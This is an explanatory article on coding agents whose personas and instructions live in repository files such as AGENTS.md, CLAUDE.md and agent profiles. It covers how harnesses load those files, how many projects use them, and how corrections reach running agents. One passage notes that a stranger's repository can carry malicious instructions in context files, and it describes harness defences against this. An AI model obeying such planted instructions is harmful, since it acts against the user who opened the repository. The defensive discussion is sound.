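# Coding agents with personas defined in repository files, and how organisations oversee them

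## Coding agents, shared repositories and platform teams

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading and editing files and running commands until it has finished a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Anthropic contrasts agents with chat assistants, which only return text that the developer must then apply. An agent makes the change itself while the developer watches, redirects it or does something else.

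Teams that work on the same code have begun to keep written instructions for their agents in files next to the code. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds general instructions for a project, such as how to build and test it and which conventions to follow. An agent profile defines one named, specialised agent. Its instructions often include a persona, which states who the agent is and how it works ("you are a testing specialist"). GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* suggests specialists such as a frontend agent that concentrates on React components and a testing agent that writes unit tests. Anyone who opens the project with a tool that supports these files gets the same text, and teams hope the agent will then behave the same way for everyone.

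### From a request to a merged change

The model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", OpenAI's Codex harness places other text before the request, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The prompt opens with standing instructions for the model and a list of available tools. It then describes the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands), including which folders Codex may write to and when it must ask the user first. The harness then adds any instructions gathered from the user's settings and the project's files, a note of the current folder and command shell, and finally the request.

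Each message in this prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex labels its description of the sandbox as a developer message and the gathered project instructions as a user message, so those instructions have the same priority as the request the user has just typed.

The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run the test suite. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps for fixing the failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the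 user without a tool call.

Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. These calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one pass. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces it with something shorter, a step developers call compaction. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and recommends putting lasting rules in a CLAUDE.md file.

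Up to this point the repaired code may exist only on one machine. The shared version is kept in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one entry in that history, with a message that describes the change. A branch is a separate line of commits, where someone can work without disturbing the main version. An issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. As of September 2026, a developer can give Copilot cloud agent a task by assigning it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent works in a temporary environment where it can edit the code and run the tests, and it creates the branch and writes the commit messages itself. GitHub limits each task to one repository, one branch and one pull request, and stops a session after 59 minutes.

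A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. Reviewers comment on it, automated tests run against it, and someone merges it into the main version once it passes. A repository can require a certain number of approvals, and for given files it can require approval from a code owner, a person or team responsible for them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two additional checks for GitHub's own agent. First, where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count towards the required number, so someone else has to review it. Second, the repository's automated workflows, which often include its tests, do not run on the agent's changes until a person clicks a button, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. A team can switch off the second check.

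In all but small companies, individual developers control few of these settings. A platform team provides and governs the tools, repositories and pipelines (the automated steps that build, test and release code) that other developers use. On GitHub's business plans, an administrator has to enable the cloud agent before anyone can assign it a task, and repository owners can opt their repositories out. Such decisions and the rules for approving pull requests existed in some form for human contributors, but governing an agent's written definition is newer.

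### Why teams store instructions

Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window and no history from earlier sessions. Merged changes remain in the repository, but the agent lacks anything the developer previously explained about the project unless a file supplies it.

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent repeating a mistake in a new session. On a Monday, an instructor reports that students on Windows cannot run a build command. The agent proposes a faulty line of configuration, which produces a folder path that does not exist on those students' machines. Forty minutes pass, with one wrong repair and one reverted change. On Wednesday, the instructor opens a new session in the same repository, asks for a similar build command for another assignment, and gets the same faulty line.

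Automatic memory is a partial remedy. Claude Code, for example, saves notes from a user's corrections and loads them at the start of later sessions. According to the slides, memory on one laptop is a hidden rule that doesn't help a colleague who uses Codex or anyone who starts from a fresh copy of the repository. A file in the repository reaches both if their tools read it, and a team can check its history to see who changed a rule and when.

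Anthropic tells users to put "what you'd otherwise re-explain" in CLAUDE.md. Good times to add an entry are when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a new teammate would need the same context. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, adds that writing these instructions down matters more as agents become more capable. Developers now hand over tasks that take hours, and a developer who no longer follows each step can't correct the agent along the way, so the guidance has to be in place before the work starts.

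### From tool-specific files to AGENTS.md

Vendors first met this need separately, with CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and different files for Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. The earliest instruction file Sharma found among the 100 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' public bookmarks) is a Copilot file that Microsoft's VS Code project added in November 2024. Teams whose members preferred different tools had to keep several copies of their instructions consistent. In *Feature Request*, the GitHub user DylanLIiii asked Anthropic to support the emerging common format because CLAUDE.md felt too specific to Claude Code.

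That common format was AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it was first used internally to give Codex a predictable way to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The format's website credits the format to a wider group of tools, including Amp, Cursor, Factory and Google's Jules. It describes the file as a README for agents, after the introductory file that most projects write for human readers.

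An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) with no required fields. The site's first example gives the commands that install the project and run its tests, followed by a few style rules, such as single quotes and no semicolons. A large project can put more files in its subfolders. The file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over the others, and the user's chat instructions override them all. Beyond these conventions, the standard is just a file name that many vendors have agreed to look for. Each vendor still decides how its harness loads the text and can change that later.

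On 9 December 2025 OpenAI gave AGENTS.md to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. OpenAI said it wanted no single company to control where the format goes. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists two other founding contributions. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, and the payments company Block gave goose, an open-source agent framework. The foundation's technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, has one representative from each of the eight top-tier ("Platinum") members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The large vendors therefore share the stewardship among themselves, although the foundation says its total membership has since grown to 146.

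Anthropic co-founded the body that oversees AGENTS.md, but Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md files by default until 18 September 2026, when Anthropic added support for them in projects without a CLAUDE.md.

### How many projects have such a file

The best available count is Sharma's, from a GitHub code search on 27 November 2026 that returned about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public repositories. The format's website gave the figure as "over 20k" in August 2025, so the number grew roughly 70-fold in fifteen months. The earlier figure is imprecise because the website showed the same rounded number for months at a time, but no plausible correction would make the growth modest. The number of CLAUDE.md files was about 1.1 million on the same day, up from 700,000 in September.

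There are more AGENTS.md files than projects using them, however, because a big repository may hold one for each of its components. OpenAI's main repository at one time had 88. Sharma therefore ran a second query for files at the root (top level) of a repository, where there can be only one, and found 719,000. An older, often repeated figure of more than 60,000 open-source projects is probably too high for the same reason. OpenAI and the Linux Foundation both gave that figure when they announced the new body, and the AGENTS.md site used it too. Sharma traces the site's number to the same kind of search, which counts files.

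GitHub-wide totals include many small and personal projects. Sharma also checked the 100 most-starred repositories and found that 52 had at least one instruction file, up from 47 two months earlier. AGENTS.md was the most common format, used by 46 projects, followed by CLAUDE.md with 23 and Copilot's file with 11; many projects keep more than one. Linux was among the projects that had recently added an instruction file. But at the end of September 2026, OpenAI deleted the root AGENTS.md from its own Codex repository, along with the rest of the repository's local guidance for agents.

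These figures measure how many people have added a file, which is weak evidence of use. A file can sit in a repository for a year without any agent loading it. If a project has both formats at its root, for example, Claude Code by default reads CLAUDE.md and ignores the other, but both are counted. A file also doesn't show that anyone thought hard about its contents, since Claude Code has a command that generates a first version and agents now write some of the later edits. The search covers only public repositories, and platform teams do much of their work in private ones. The totals are also only for context files, so they don't show how many teams have defined named agents with personas.

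Sharma's more basic caution is that an instruction file "is not binding". The harness places the text in the prompt beside the task, the code and the output of every tool, and nothing in that process checks whether the agent followed it. Anthropic similarly describes its own files as context, not enforced configuration. An organisation can decide every word of an AGENTS.md file or agent profile, require a code owner to approve each change, and deliver the file to every developer on the project, but none of this guarantees that the agent will follow it.

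## What a repository file can define about an agent

An AGENTS.md file only adds text to the model's prompt, but other files in a repository can start a second agent, run a script at a set moment or take a tool away from the model. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI and found eight mechanisms for configuring an agent. All five tools supported context files and skills, but none supported all eight mechanisms.

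### The eight mechanisms

Context files, rules and commands all give the model text to read. The harness loads a context file in every session. Cursor keeps its rules in a separate folder and supplies them to the model as system-level instructions. A command is a stored prompt that reaches the model only when a developer types the command's name.

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, reference documents or templates. When a skill is relevant to its task, the agent reads the instructions and continues in the same conversation. A subagent is a second agent that takes over a task from the first. It works in its own context window and returns only its result, so it can read long logs without filling the first agent's context.

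Settings, hooks and MCP servers depend on software. Settings configure the harness. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as when a subagent starts. An MCP server is a program that uses the Model Context Protocol to give the agent extra tools, for example to control a web browser.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What happens to its contents |
|---|---|---|
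| Context files | The harness, in each session | The model reads them as text |
| Rules | The harness, when it assembles the instructions | In Cursor, the model reads them as text |
| Commands | The user, by typing a name | The model reads the stored prompt |
| Skills | The agent, when a task calls for one | The model reads the instructions; software runs any scripts |
| Subagents | Another agent, or a user who asks for one | The subagent's model reads the instructions; the harness applies the settings |
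| Settings | The harness, when it loads its configuration | Software applies them |
| Hooks | A set point in the agent's work | Software runs the script |
| MCP servers | The model, by calling one of the server's tools | Software carries out the call |

A team can often pursue the same goal through more than one mechanism. For example, if it wants all new code formatted automatically, it can write "run the formatter before you finish" in AGENTS.md, but the result then depends on whether the model follows that instruction. It can instead attach the formatter to a hook, so that the harness runs it every time.

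Skills can include scripts and other resources, but in practice most are only text. Of the 601 skills that Galster and colleagues found in public repositories, 514 contained only an instruction file.

### GitHub's agent profile, field by field

A team would normally put a persona in a subagent file. GitHub calls its version a custom agent and defines it in an agent profile, a Markdown file in the repository's `.github/agents` folder. The profile opens with settings in YAML, a plain format of names and values, followed by written instructions. GitHub's *Custom agents configuration* includes a short example called "implementation-planner", an agent that plans changes and leaves the coding to others.

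The **description** is the only setting GitHub requires. The planner's description is one line about creating implementation plans and technical specifications. Copilot cloud agent can choose a custom agent based on the task, without being told to, so a vague description may lead it to choose the wrong agent.

The planner's `tools` field lists `read`, `search` and `edit`, so the planner can open files, search the code and write its plans. It can't run commands, which would need `execute`, or pass work to another custom agent, which would need `agent`. The list also filters tools from MCP servers, so the planner gets none of those. If the author omits the field, the agent gets every available tool, and an empty list gives it none. The `edit` tool is not limited to documents, so only the written instructions steer the planner away from changing source code.

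**Model.** The planner has no model entry, so it uses the default. A team could specify a stronger model for difficult planning or a cheaper one for routine work.

**Invocation controls.** Two yes-or-no settings determine how the agent can be started. With `disable-model-invocation` on, Copilot can't pick the agent automatically, so a person has to select it. With `user-invocable` off, only other software can call it. The planner sets neither, so Copilot can pick it automatically and people can select it. GitHub has retired an older setting, `infer`, that covered part of this.

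**MCP servers.** A profile can define its own MCP servers, listing the command that starts each one and the tools it offers. The planner has none. If a server needs a password, the profile contains only the name of a secret, and an administrator stores the value in GitHub's settings for the repository or organisation. Copilot in VS Code and other code editors ignores this field, so an agent that depends on such a server may work on GitHub but lack the server's tools in a developer's editor.

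GitHub allows an **instruction body** of up to 30,000 characters, and the planner's has fewer than 1,000. It opens with the persona, "You are a technical planning specialist", and then lists five responsibilities, such as breaking requirements into tasks and documenting data models. It ends with the headings and acceptance criteria each plan should have, and a request to concentrate on documentation rather than code.

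The remaining fields are minor. They set a display name, restrict the profile to VS Code or to GitHub's products, and attach notes for the team.

The planner's instructions make a good example because they would suit almost any project, but a working profile needs more detail. GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*, which draws on more than 2,500 files in public repositories, attributes most failures to vagueness. It recommends giving the agent a specific job and covering six areas: commands, testing, project structure, code style, git workflow (how to handle branches and commits) and boundaries. Its sample documentation agent reads code from one folder and writes to another. The sample includes exact commands for building the documentation and checking its formatting, and it groups boundaries under three headings: always do, ask first and never do. The most common helpful constraint in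 the public files was "Never commit secrets".

That advice is sensible, but the figure of 2,500 makes it seem better supported than it is. The post divides the files into those that work and those that fail without explaining how it measured either. It shows what people write in these files and what one experienced author thinks helps.

### The equivalents in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The other three tools use the same basic design, a file with settings and a block of instructions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and Cursor's *Subagents* describe their formats as of November 2026. The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Subagents* as of June 2026, when OpenAI warned that the format might change.

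| | Copilot | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | `.github/agents` | `.claude/agents` | `.codex/agents` | `.cursor/agents` |
| File type | Markdown | Markdown | TOML, a configuration format | Markdown |
| Required fields | Description | Name and description | Name, description and instructions | None |
| Main limits on actions | List of allowed tools | Lists of allowed and denied tools; permission mode | Sandbox mode, such as read-only | A read-only switch |

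Claude Code's format is the most detailed. A file can limit the number of turns a subagent takes, give it a memory folder that lasts between sessions, or have it work in a separate copy of the repository. It can also load particular skills and attach hooks and MCP servers for that subagent alone. The instructions in the body of the file replace Claude Code's own system prompt for the subagent, but the project's CLAUDE.md files still load unless the author turns them off.

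Codex applies each file's settings on top of the parent session's configuration, and any optional setting the file omits keeps the parent's value. OpenAI's main example splits pull request review among three read-only agents. An explorer on a fast model traces the relevant code, a reviewer on a stronger model looks for bugs and security problems, and a documentation researcher checks outside interfaces through its own MCP server.

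The tools also differ in when they start a subagent. Claude Code and Cursor start one automatically when a task matches the subagent's description, and a user can also ask for one by name. In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Newer OpenAI documentation describes an "Ultra" setting at which the model may start them without being asked.

An agent doesn't always run on the model named in its file. Cursor substitutes another if an administrator has blocked the named model or the user's plan doesn't include it. In Claude Code, the parent agent can choose a different model when it starts the subagent. A forum post, *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, reports that several subagents ran on the parent's model instead of the one the user had assigned, which used up the quota almost at once. That is a single unconfirmed report, but it's worth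 checking which model a subagent used, which both Claude Code and Cursor show.

Teams that use several tools can reuse some of this work. GitHub accepts Claude Code's names for common tools, such as `Bash` and `Grep`, and Cursor reads the files in `.claude/agents`. But the limits in a shared file may not apply in every product. Cursor lists only five fields, none of them for tools, and its subagents inherit all of the parent's tools. A Claude Code reviewer whose tool list excludes editing may therefore be able to edit when Cursor runs it. Adding Cursor's `readonly: true` to the same file should prevent this without affecting Claude Code, which ignores fields it doesn't recognise.

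The same leniency hides mistakes, because a misspelled field in a Claude Code file produces no error in the session. If the author misspells `tools`, the agent loads with every tool available to subagents.

### One agent for each workflow

GitHub's *From one-off prompts to workflows* has sample profiles for four recurring jobs, which illustrate why a team might write separate profiles instead of putting all its guidance in one general file.

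The security audit agent runs the team's usual scanners on the repositories that a user names, looking for leaked passwords, known weaknesses in the software each project depends on and risky patterns in its code. The agent then writes a checklist sorted by severity, with an owner and next steps for each finding. If a repository has no list of code owners, the profile supplies default owners, such as the infrastructure team's on-call staff for the `terraform` folder. If a scanner is missing, the agent must report a high-severity gap and not invent results.

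The infrastructure compliance agent reviews infrastructure as code, meaning files that a program uses to set up servers, networks and access rights. Most of its profile is policy: nothing may be open to the public internet without explicit approval, storage must be encrypted, and access rights may not use wildcards that grant everything at once. The agent grades each problem by risk and recommends that the human reviewer approve the change, ask for corrections or block it.

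To write release notes, the agent collects the pull requests merged since the last release and sorts them under headings such as Added, Fixed and Security. It may change only the project's CHANGELOG.md file unless the user asks for more. If a pull request's title is unclear, the agent should read the description or ask, and must not guess how the change affects users.

The incident response agent needs the name of a service and a time window. It gathers error rates, failing parts of the service, relevant logs and any new version released within two hours of the window, then fills in the team's report template. It writes "unknown" for missing data and must label any suspected cause as a hypothesis.

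Separate profiles keep the instructions for one job from applying to another. If all of these instructions were in one AGENTS.md file, a rule such as "Only modify CHANGELOG.md" would need a condition attached, because it suits writing release notes but not fixing a bug. A developer who wanted to change the colour of a button would also load the incident template and the encryption policy. In Claude Code, a subagent's instructions load only when that subagent runs, and until then the main agent has only its description. A general file also can't give each job its own tools or model. In GitHub's samples, only the incident agent lists `curl`, a program for making network requests.

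Separate files can duplicate instructions. Three of the four samples repeat the instruction to keep secrets out of the output, and the copies can become inconsistent when someone edits one and forgets the others. Rules that apply to every job belong in the shared context file, provided the specialised agents load it. Some jobs don't need their own agent. Cursor names "generate a changelog" as a task for a skill, because it is short and gains little from a separate context window. By that test, the case for a separate agent is weakest for release notes and strongest for incident response, which involves large volumes of logs. GitHub did not compare its four profiles with a single combined file, so the argument for them is based on how harnesses load text, not on measured results.

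The samples' tool lists are also worth checking before reuse. They name programs such as `git` and `terraform`, but according to GitHub's reference, the entries should be ones such as `execute` and `read`, and Copilot ignores names it doesn't recognise. Taken literally, this means the security audit profile's agent could be unable to run any scanners. Listing `execute` should fix this.

### Borderline files

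An AGENTS.md file that opens with "you are a senior engineer" contains a persona, but it is still a context file, not an agent profile. It doesn't create a named agent that someone could select, and it can't set tools or a model. Every agent that loads the file receives the persona, including specialised agents. In Claude Code, a documentation subagent would by default receive both "you are a senior engineer" from the project's CLAUDE.md and "you are a technical writer" from its own file. It is therefore better to define roles in profiles and keep the context file for facts about the project.

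A profile can also restrict an agent's tools without including role text, which leaves the agent without a persona. One complete profile from Anthropic, "safe-researcher", has only a name, a description and a list of four tools. The description calls it a research agent, but that text is meant to help the main agent decide when to delegate. Such an agent may still behave quite differently from the main one because it has fewer tools, although this one keeps the command shell, which is a large exception to the restriction. Codex doesn't allow such a profile because its format requires instructions.

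GitHub's terminology is the most confusing case. *How to write a great agents.md* uses "agents.md" to mean agent profiles, which are separate from the AGENTS.md standard, and its example belongs at `.github/agents/docs-agent.md`. A reader who confused the two might put a tool list at the top of the project's AGENTS.md, where the model would read it as ordinary text and it would not restrict any tools. When GitHub launched custom agents on 28 October 2025, it also called them "agent personas", although a profile can work without a persona.

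The confusion also affects the evidence. GitHub's post introduces custom agents as a recent feature and then reports on more than 2,500 "agents.md" files. Many of these were probably ordinary context files, since the six kinds of detail the post recommends are largely what a project's AGENTS.md would contain. The post doesn't separate context files from custom agent files, so readers can't tell from its figure how many projects had defined specialised agents.

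### How many projects define their own agents

Galster and colleagues avoided that problem by using file names and locations to tell the mechanisms apart. They started with open-source GitHub projects that were created before 2024, were still active in mid-2025 and had at least two contributors. They then removed projects without clear signs of engineering practice, such as documented building and testing, which left 32,564 repositories. In February 2026, 2,853 of these contained configuration for at least one AI coding tool.

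In that group, 2,586 repositories, nearly all of them, had context files, and 158 had skills. Only 131 repositories, under 5% of the group and about 0.4% of the projects examined, defined any subagents. They defined 450 subagents in total, with a median of two per repository and a maximum of 17.

These numbers are probably too low for late 2026. Codex had no subagent files when the researchers checked. OpenAI made them generally available on 16 March 2026, and the developer and blogger Willison (2026) found them very similar to Claude Code's. The sample also left out private code and any project begun since 2024, and newer projects may be more likely to have used agents from the start. As with Sharma's counts, a file's presence doesn't prove that anyone used it, but about 72% of the 2,853 repositories also had commits that an AI tool had openly signed.

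Most teams in the sample that had subagents had only one or two, and few teams had as many as vendors' examples might suggest. Cursor recommends starting with two or three. It warns against creating 50 or more with vague instructions, because the main agent then can't determine when to use each one.

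## How a stored persona differs from a one-off prompt

Suppose a developer writes a 200-word prompt that makes a coding agent act as a database specialist. It states the role and then gives rules, such as that every change to a table needs a script that can reverse it. On Monday she pastes the prompt into a Claude Code session, and on Tuesday she saves the same text in the project's CLAUDE.md and starts a new session.

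For the model, a session with a persona stored in CLAUDE.md begins almost the same way as one where the user pastes in the same text. Anthropic explains that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and a pasted persona is also a user message. There is no obvious reason to expect better database work from one session than from the other.

If a developer commits the file that defines a specialist persona, each of her colleagues gets that persona the next time they pull the shared code, whether or not they wanted it.

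When people call a persona persistent, they may mean that it lasts through a long session, that it is there in the next session, or that it reaches other people. They may also be thinking of memory that the agent writes itself. Claude Code treats these cases differently:

| Text in Claude Code | After compaction | In a new session | For a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the chat | Only what the summary keeps | Absent | Absent |
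| CLAUDE.md at the project's root | Reloaded from disk | Loads at the start | Loads once they have the commit |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Absent until the agent works on a file there again | Loads when the agent first works on a file there | The same, once they have the commit |
| Body of a subagent file | Stays in the subagent's system prompt | Loads when the subagent runs | The same, once they have the commit |
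| Notes the agent writes | Reloaded from disk | The start of the index loads | Absent |

### Within one session

Saving a persona in a file doesn't by itself give it more authority. In CLAUDE.md, the persona has the same role as a typed message, while in a subagent's file it becomes the subagent's system prompt. Moving it from CLAUDE.md to a subagent file therefore changes its priority. A developer can also give a persona system-level priority without a shared file, by passing it to Claude Code with the launch option `--append-system-prompt`.

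The file makes a clearer difference once the conversation is long enough for compaction. Claude Code then reloads the full text of the root CLAUDE.md from disk. The words pasted on Monday are part of the conversation history, so Claude Code summarises them with everything else. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary takes up 12% of the space of the messages it replaces. At that rate the 200 words would shrink to about 24, although a summary meant to preserve the user's requests might keep more of them.

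After compaction, Claude Code restores the skills the agent has used, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of a word) and up to 25,000 tokens in total, so the most important instructions should come near the top of each skill. Anthropic recommends putting a rule that must survive compaction in the root CLAUDE.md rather than in a subfolder's file. Even then, the agent may follow the rule less reliably late in a long session.

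Other harnesses handle the pasted version differently. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Seven have a model summarise the history once it passes a threshold, but they keep different parts of it word for word. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, so the 200 words should return in full. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, keeps the first three messages and the most recent ones, so a persona pasted at the very start would probably stay intact. Gemini CLI keeps the latest 30% of the history, so the same early message would go into the summary.

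Source code is good evidence of what a harness does with text, and better than a vendor's description. For Claude Code, however, the researchers had only a circulated snapshot of the source. They also did not test how the agents behaved.

### Across an organisation

On Monday, only the person who wrote the persona was using it. If the agent did something odd, she could guess why, and she could remove the persona by starting a new chat. A colleague who joins the project on Wednesday may not know the persona exists, and may think the agent requires reversal scripts because of the underlying model.

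Much of what the agent works from is invisible in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulated session, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request, and none of that earlier text appears in the terminal. The project's CLAUDE.md accounts for 1,800 of those tokens. Users can run the `/context` command to list the instruction files that loaded at launch.

They can also opt out to some extent. A Claude Code setting skips chosen CLAUDE.md files, which helps in a large repository where other teams' instructions would otherwise load. The setting can't skip a CLAUDE.md that an organisation has installed centrally on its machines. That file loads for every user in every repository unless someone starts a session with all CLAUDE.md loading switched off.

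A developer can lose the shared persona by accident. Suppose a project defines a database specialist persona in AGENTS.md, and one developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md with a few preferences. By default, Claude Code then stops reading AGENTS.md, but only for her. Her agent no longer has the persona, and nothing in the shared repository shows this.

The Git history also makes a stored persona easier to investigate. A pasted prompt remains only in the session's transcript, and Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period. If Monday's session produced a bad change to a table, a reviewer months later might be unable to tell that a persona was involved.

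Errors in a stored persona do more harm than errors in a one-off prompt. A bad or outdated rule in a committed file enters every new session on the project until someone corrects it, while one in a pasted prompt affects only that session.

### Reread, not learned

A team's database agent gets the team's conventions from a 200-word file that the harness loads afresh in each session. Loading the file does not train the model, which may be the same one a colleague is using for front-end work. After a year of use, the agent still has the same 200 words, and its only information about the tables it has changed is what the repository's files and their history show. If the team deletes the persona file, the next session starts without the persona.

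Memory that the agent itself writes comes closer to learning, but it too is text on disk that the harness loads later. In Claude Code, the agent may choose to save corrections, a user's preferences, or a project decision that the code doesn't reveal. It keeps an index and separate files by topic. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, and the agent opens the other files when it needs them.

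Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses now differ most in who writes these memories and who checks them. Codex is the most autonomous. A background process extracts notes from recent sessions, and a subagent without network access merges them into files. Gemini CLI also has a subagent go through finished sessions, but it puts its proposals in an inbox for the user to review and apply. Hermes limits memory to two files, of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Pi, a deliberately small harness, keeps no memory beyond the session record.

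Claude Code and Codex store memory on the user's machine, so two developers with identical profiles can get different behaviour from their agents. OpenHands instead instructs the model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md. Once someone commits that file, a note from one agent's session becomes an instruction for the whole team. A reviewer should read the note as carefully as a colleague's edit.

### How the harness finds the files

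For example, a repository might have one AGENTS.md at its root and another in its `payments` folder. A developer starts her agent at the root and asks it to fix a payments bug.

Codex collects its instructions once per run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It first reads a personal file in the user's home directory, which applies to all her projects. It then searches from the project's root down to the folder where she started Codex. Because she started it at the root, the search ends there and leaves out the `payments` file. If she had started it in `payments`, Codex would have added that file after the root one.

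Codex joins the files end to end and gives the closest one precedence only by putting it last. If the root file specifies tabs and the `payments` file specifies spaces, the model receives both instructions and has to determine which applies. Claude Code joins its files the same way, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

Claude Code would load the `payments` instructions partway through the job. At launch, it loads the CLAUDE.md files in the starting folder and all the folders above it, and it adds a subfolder's file when the agent first reads or edits another file there. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, an open-source harness, likewise load nested AGENTS.md files when the agent reads something under their folders. Loading these files later saves space in the context window, but an agent that plans its repair before opening anything in `payments`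 will do so without that folder's rules.

Harnesses also differ in which file names they look for. OpenCode checks for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md and uses the first it finds. Hermes checks for its own file first, and OpenHands accepts several formats. If a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md describe different personas, the persona a developer gets may depend on which harness they use.

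Opening a stranger's repository is also risky, because the harness may load a persona that the stranger wrote. Gemini CLI checks the user's list of trusted folders before it loads a project's context files. Hermes scans each context file for signs of malicious instructions and rejects the whole file if it finds any. Pi asks the user to trust a project before it loads the project's extensions and skills, but it loads context files regardless and, according to its documentation, can't protect users from harmful instructions in them.

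Folder trust is a coarse test even where it covers context files. Gemini CLI checks the folder, not the persona's wording, so a later edit to the persona in a trusted folder should load without asking the user again.

### What a subagent starts with

The developer now moves the specialist into a subagent file. In Claude Code, the specialist starts each job with its own instructions, the project's CLAUDE.md, a few details about its environment and the task the main agent wrote for it. It doesn't get the conversation so far or the main session's memory.

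If a developer tells the main agent in chat to leave the billing tables alone, a specialist subagent will receive that instruction only if the main agent repeats it in the task. If the instruction is in CLAUDE.md, the subagent receives it without anyone having to remember to pass it on. Stored instructions have their clearest advantage over typed ones when the agent divides its work.

Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip CLAUDE.md to keep research quick and cheap, so a plan may ignore a project convention. A fork is a Claude Code subagent that inherits the entire conversation. Codex can pass a subagent the full history, only the last few turns or none of it. When it passes history, it keeps the messages and final answers but drops the tool calls and reasoning. A persona pasted into the conversation could therefore reach a Codex subagent that starts with the full history,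 but not one that starts with none.

A subagent sends little back to the agent that called it. In Anthropic's simulated session, a research subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. If the subagent followed a bad rule, the result may not show it.

### Correcting a persona in the middle of a task

Suppose the team also keeps the specialist as a GitHub agent profile, with a rule to remove any column that no code in the repository refers to. At 10:00 someone assigns Copilot cloud agent an issue using that profile, and at 10:30 the agent opens a pull request that deletes three columns. A colleague points out that the finance team's reports, in another repository, depend on one of them. At 11:00 the team merges a correction to the profile. At 11:15 a reviewer asks the agent, in a comment on the pull request, to restore the column and tidy up the rest.

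The agent will respond with the old persona. As of June 2026, GitHub identifies each version of a profile by its Git commit. It selects the latest version on the relevant branch when someone assigns the task, and uses that version for all interactions within the pull request. The reviewer asked directly for the column to be restored, so the agent will probably restore it. But the faulty rule is still in the agent's instructions, and the agent could delete another column in the same revision.

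A new task can still use a faulty profile after someone has corrected it. GitHub looks for the profile on the task's branch, so a branch created before the correction keeps the faulty version until someone merges the correction into it.

GitLab, which hosts repositories and has its own coding agents, said in May 2026 that new or updated custom rules apply only to new conversations or flows (automated sequences of agent work). Codex should likewise apply edits to AGENTS.md only to new runs, since it gathers its instructions when a run starts.

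Claude Code applies some corrections sooner. As of November 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Code detects an edited subagent file within a few seconds and uses the new text at the next delegation. The edit must be on the developer's own disk, so a colleague's merged correction has no effect there until she pulls it. An edit to the root CLAUDE.md should reach a running session by the next compaction, when Claude Code rereads the file. The project's rules could therefore change partway through a task without anyone choosing the timing.

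Keeping one version of the instructions for the whole pull request lets a reviewer judge the work against a single text and prevents a hasty correction from disrupting a dozen tasks at once. That is probably the right default for rules about naming or style. It is a poor fit for a rule that is destroying data, because merging a correction appears to fix the problem while agents already at work continue to follow the old rule.

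After editing the file, the team must therefore also find the sessions and open pull requests that began under the faulty version. On GitHub, the surest remedy is to close the affected pull request and assign the issue again from a branch that contains the correction. Someone must still inspect the code that agents wrote earlier, including anything already merged, because even a harness that switched to the new text immediately would not change that code.

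### Branching and merging personas

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system from Amazon that uses more of Git's features to manage personas. Each persona consists of three Markdown files, which contain working instructions, a personality and long-term memories. An agent that adopts a persona gets its own branch of these files. It can edit its copy without affecting other agents, and it can pull in newer versions of the shared persona.

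In the database example, the specialist might add a memory that finance reports depend on columns that don't appear in the repository's code. A human could review the memory and publish it to the shared persona. New agents would then start with it, and existing ones could pull it in. Only a human can publish, because the text goes at the top of the system prompt of every agent that adopts the persona.

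This would let work in progress pick up a correction, which GitHub's fixed version does not allow. The correction might still not take effect immediately, because L3M assembles the system prompt when an agent starts. It also lets an agent's own notes become part of the team's instructions after review, whereas in Gemini CLI's inbox a user approves them for a single project.

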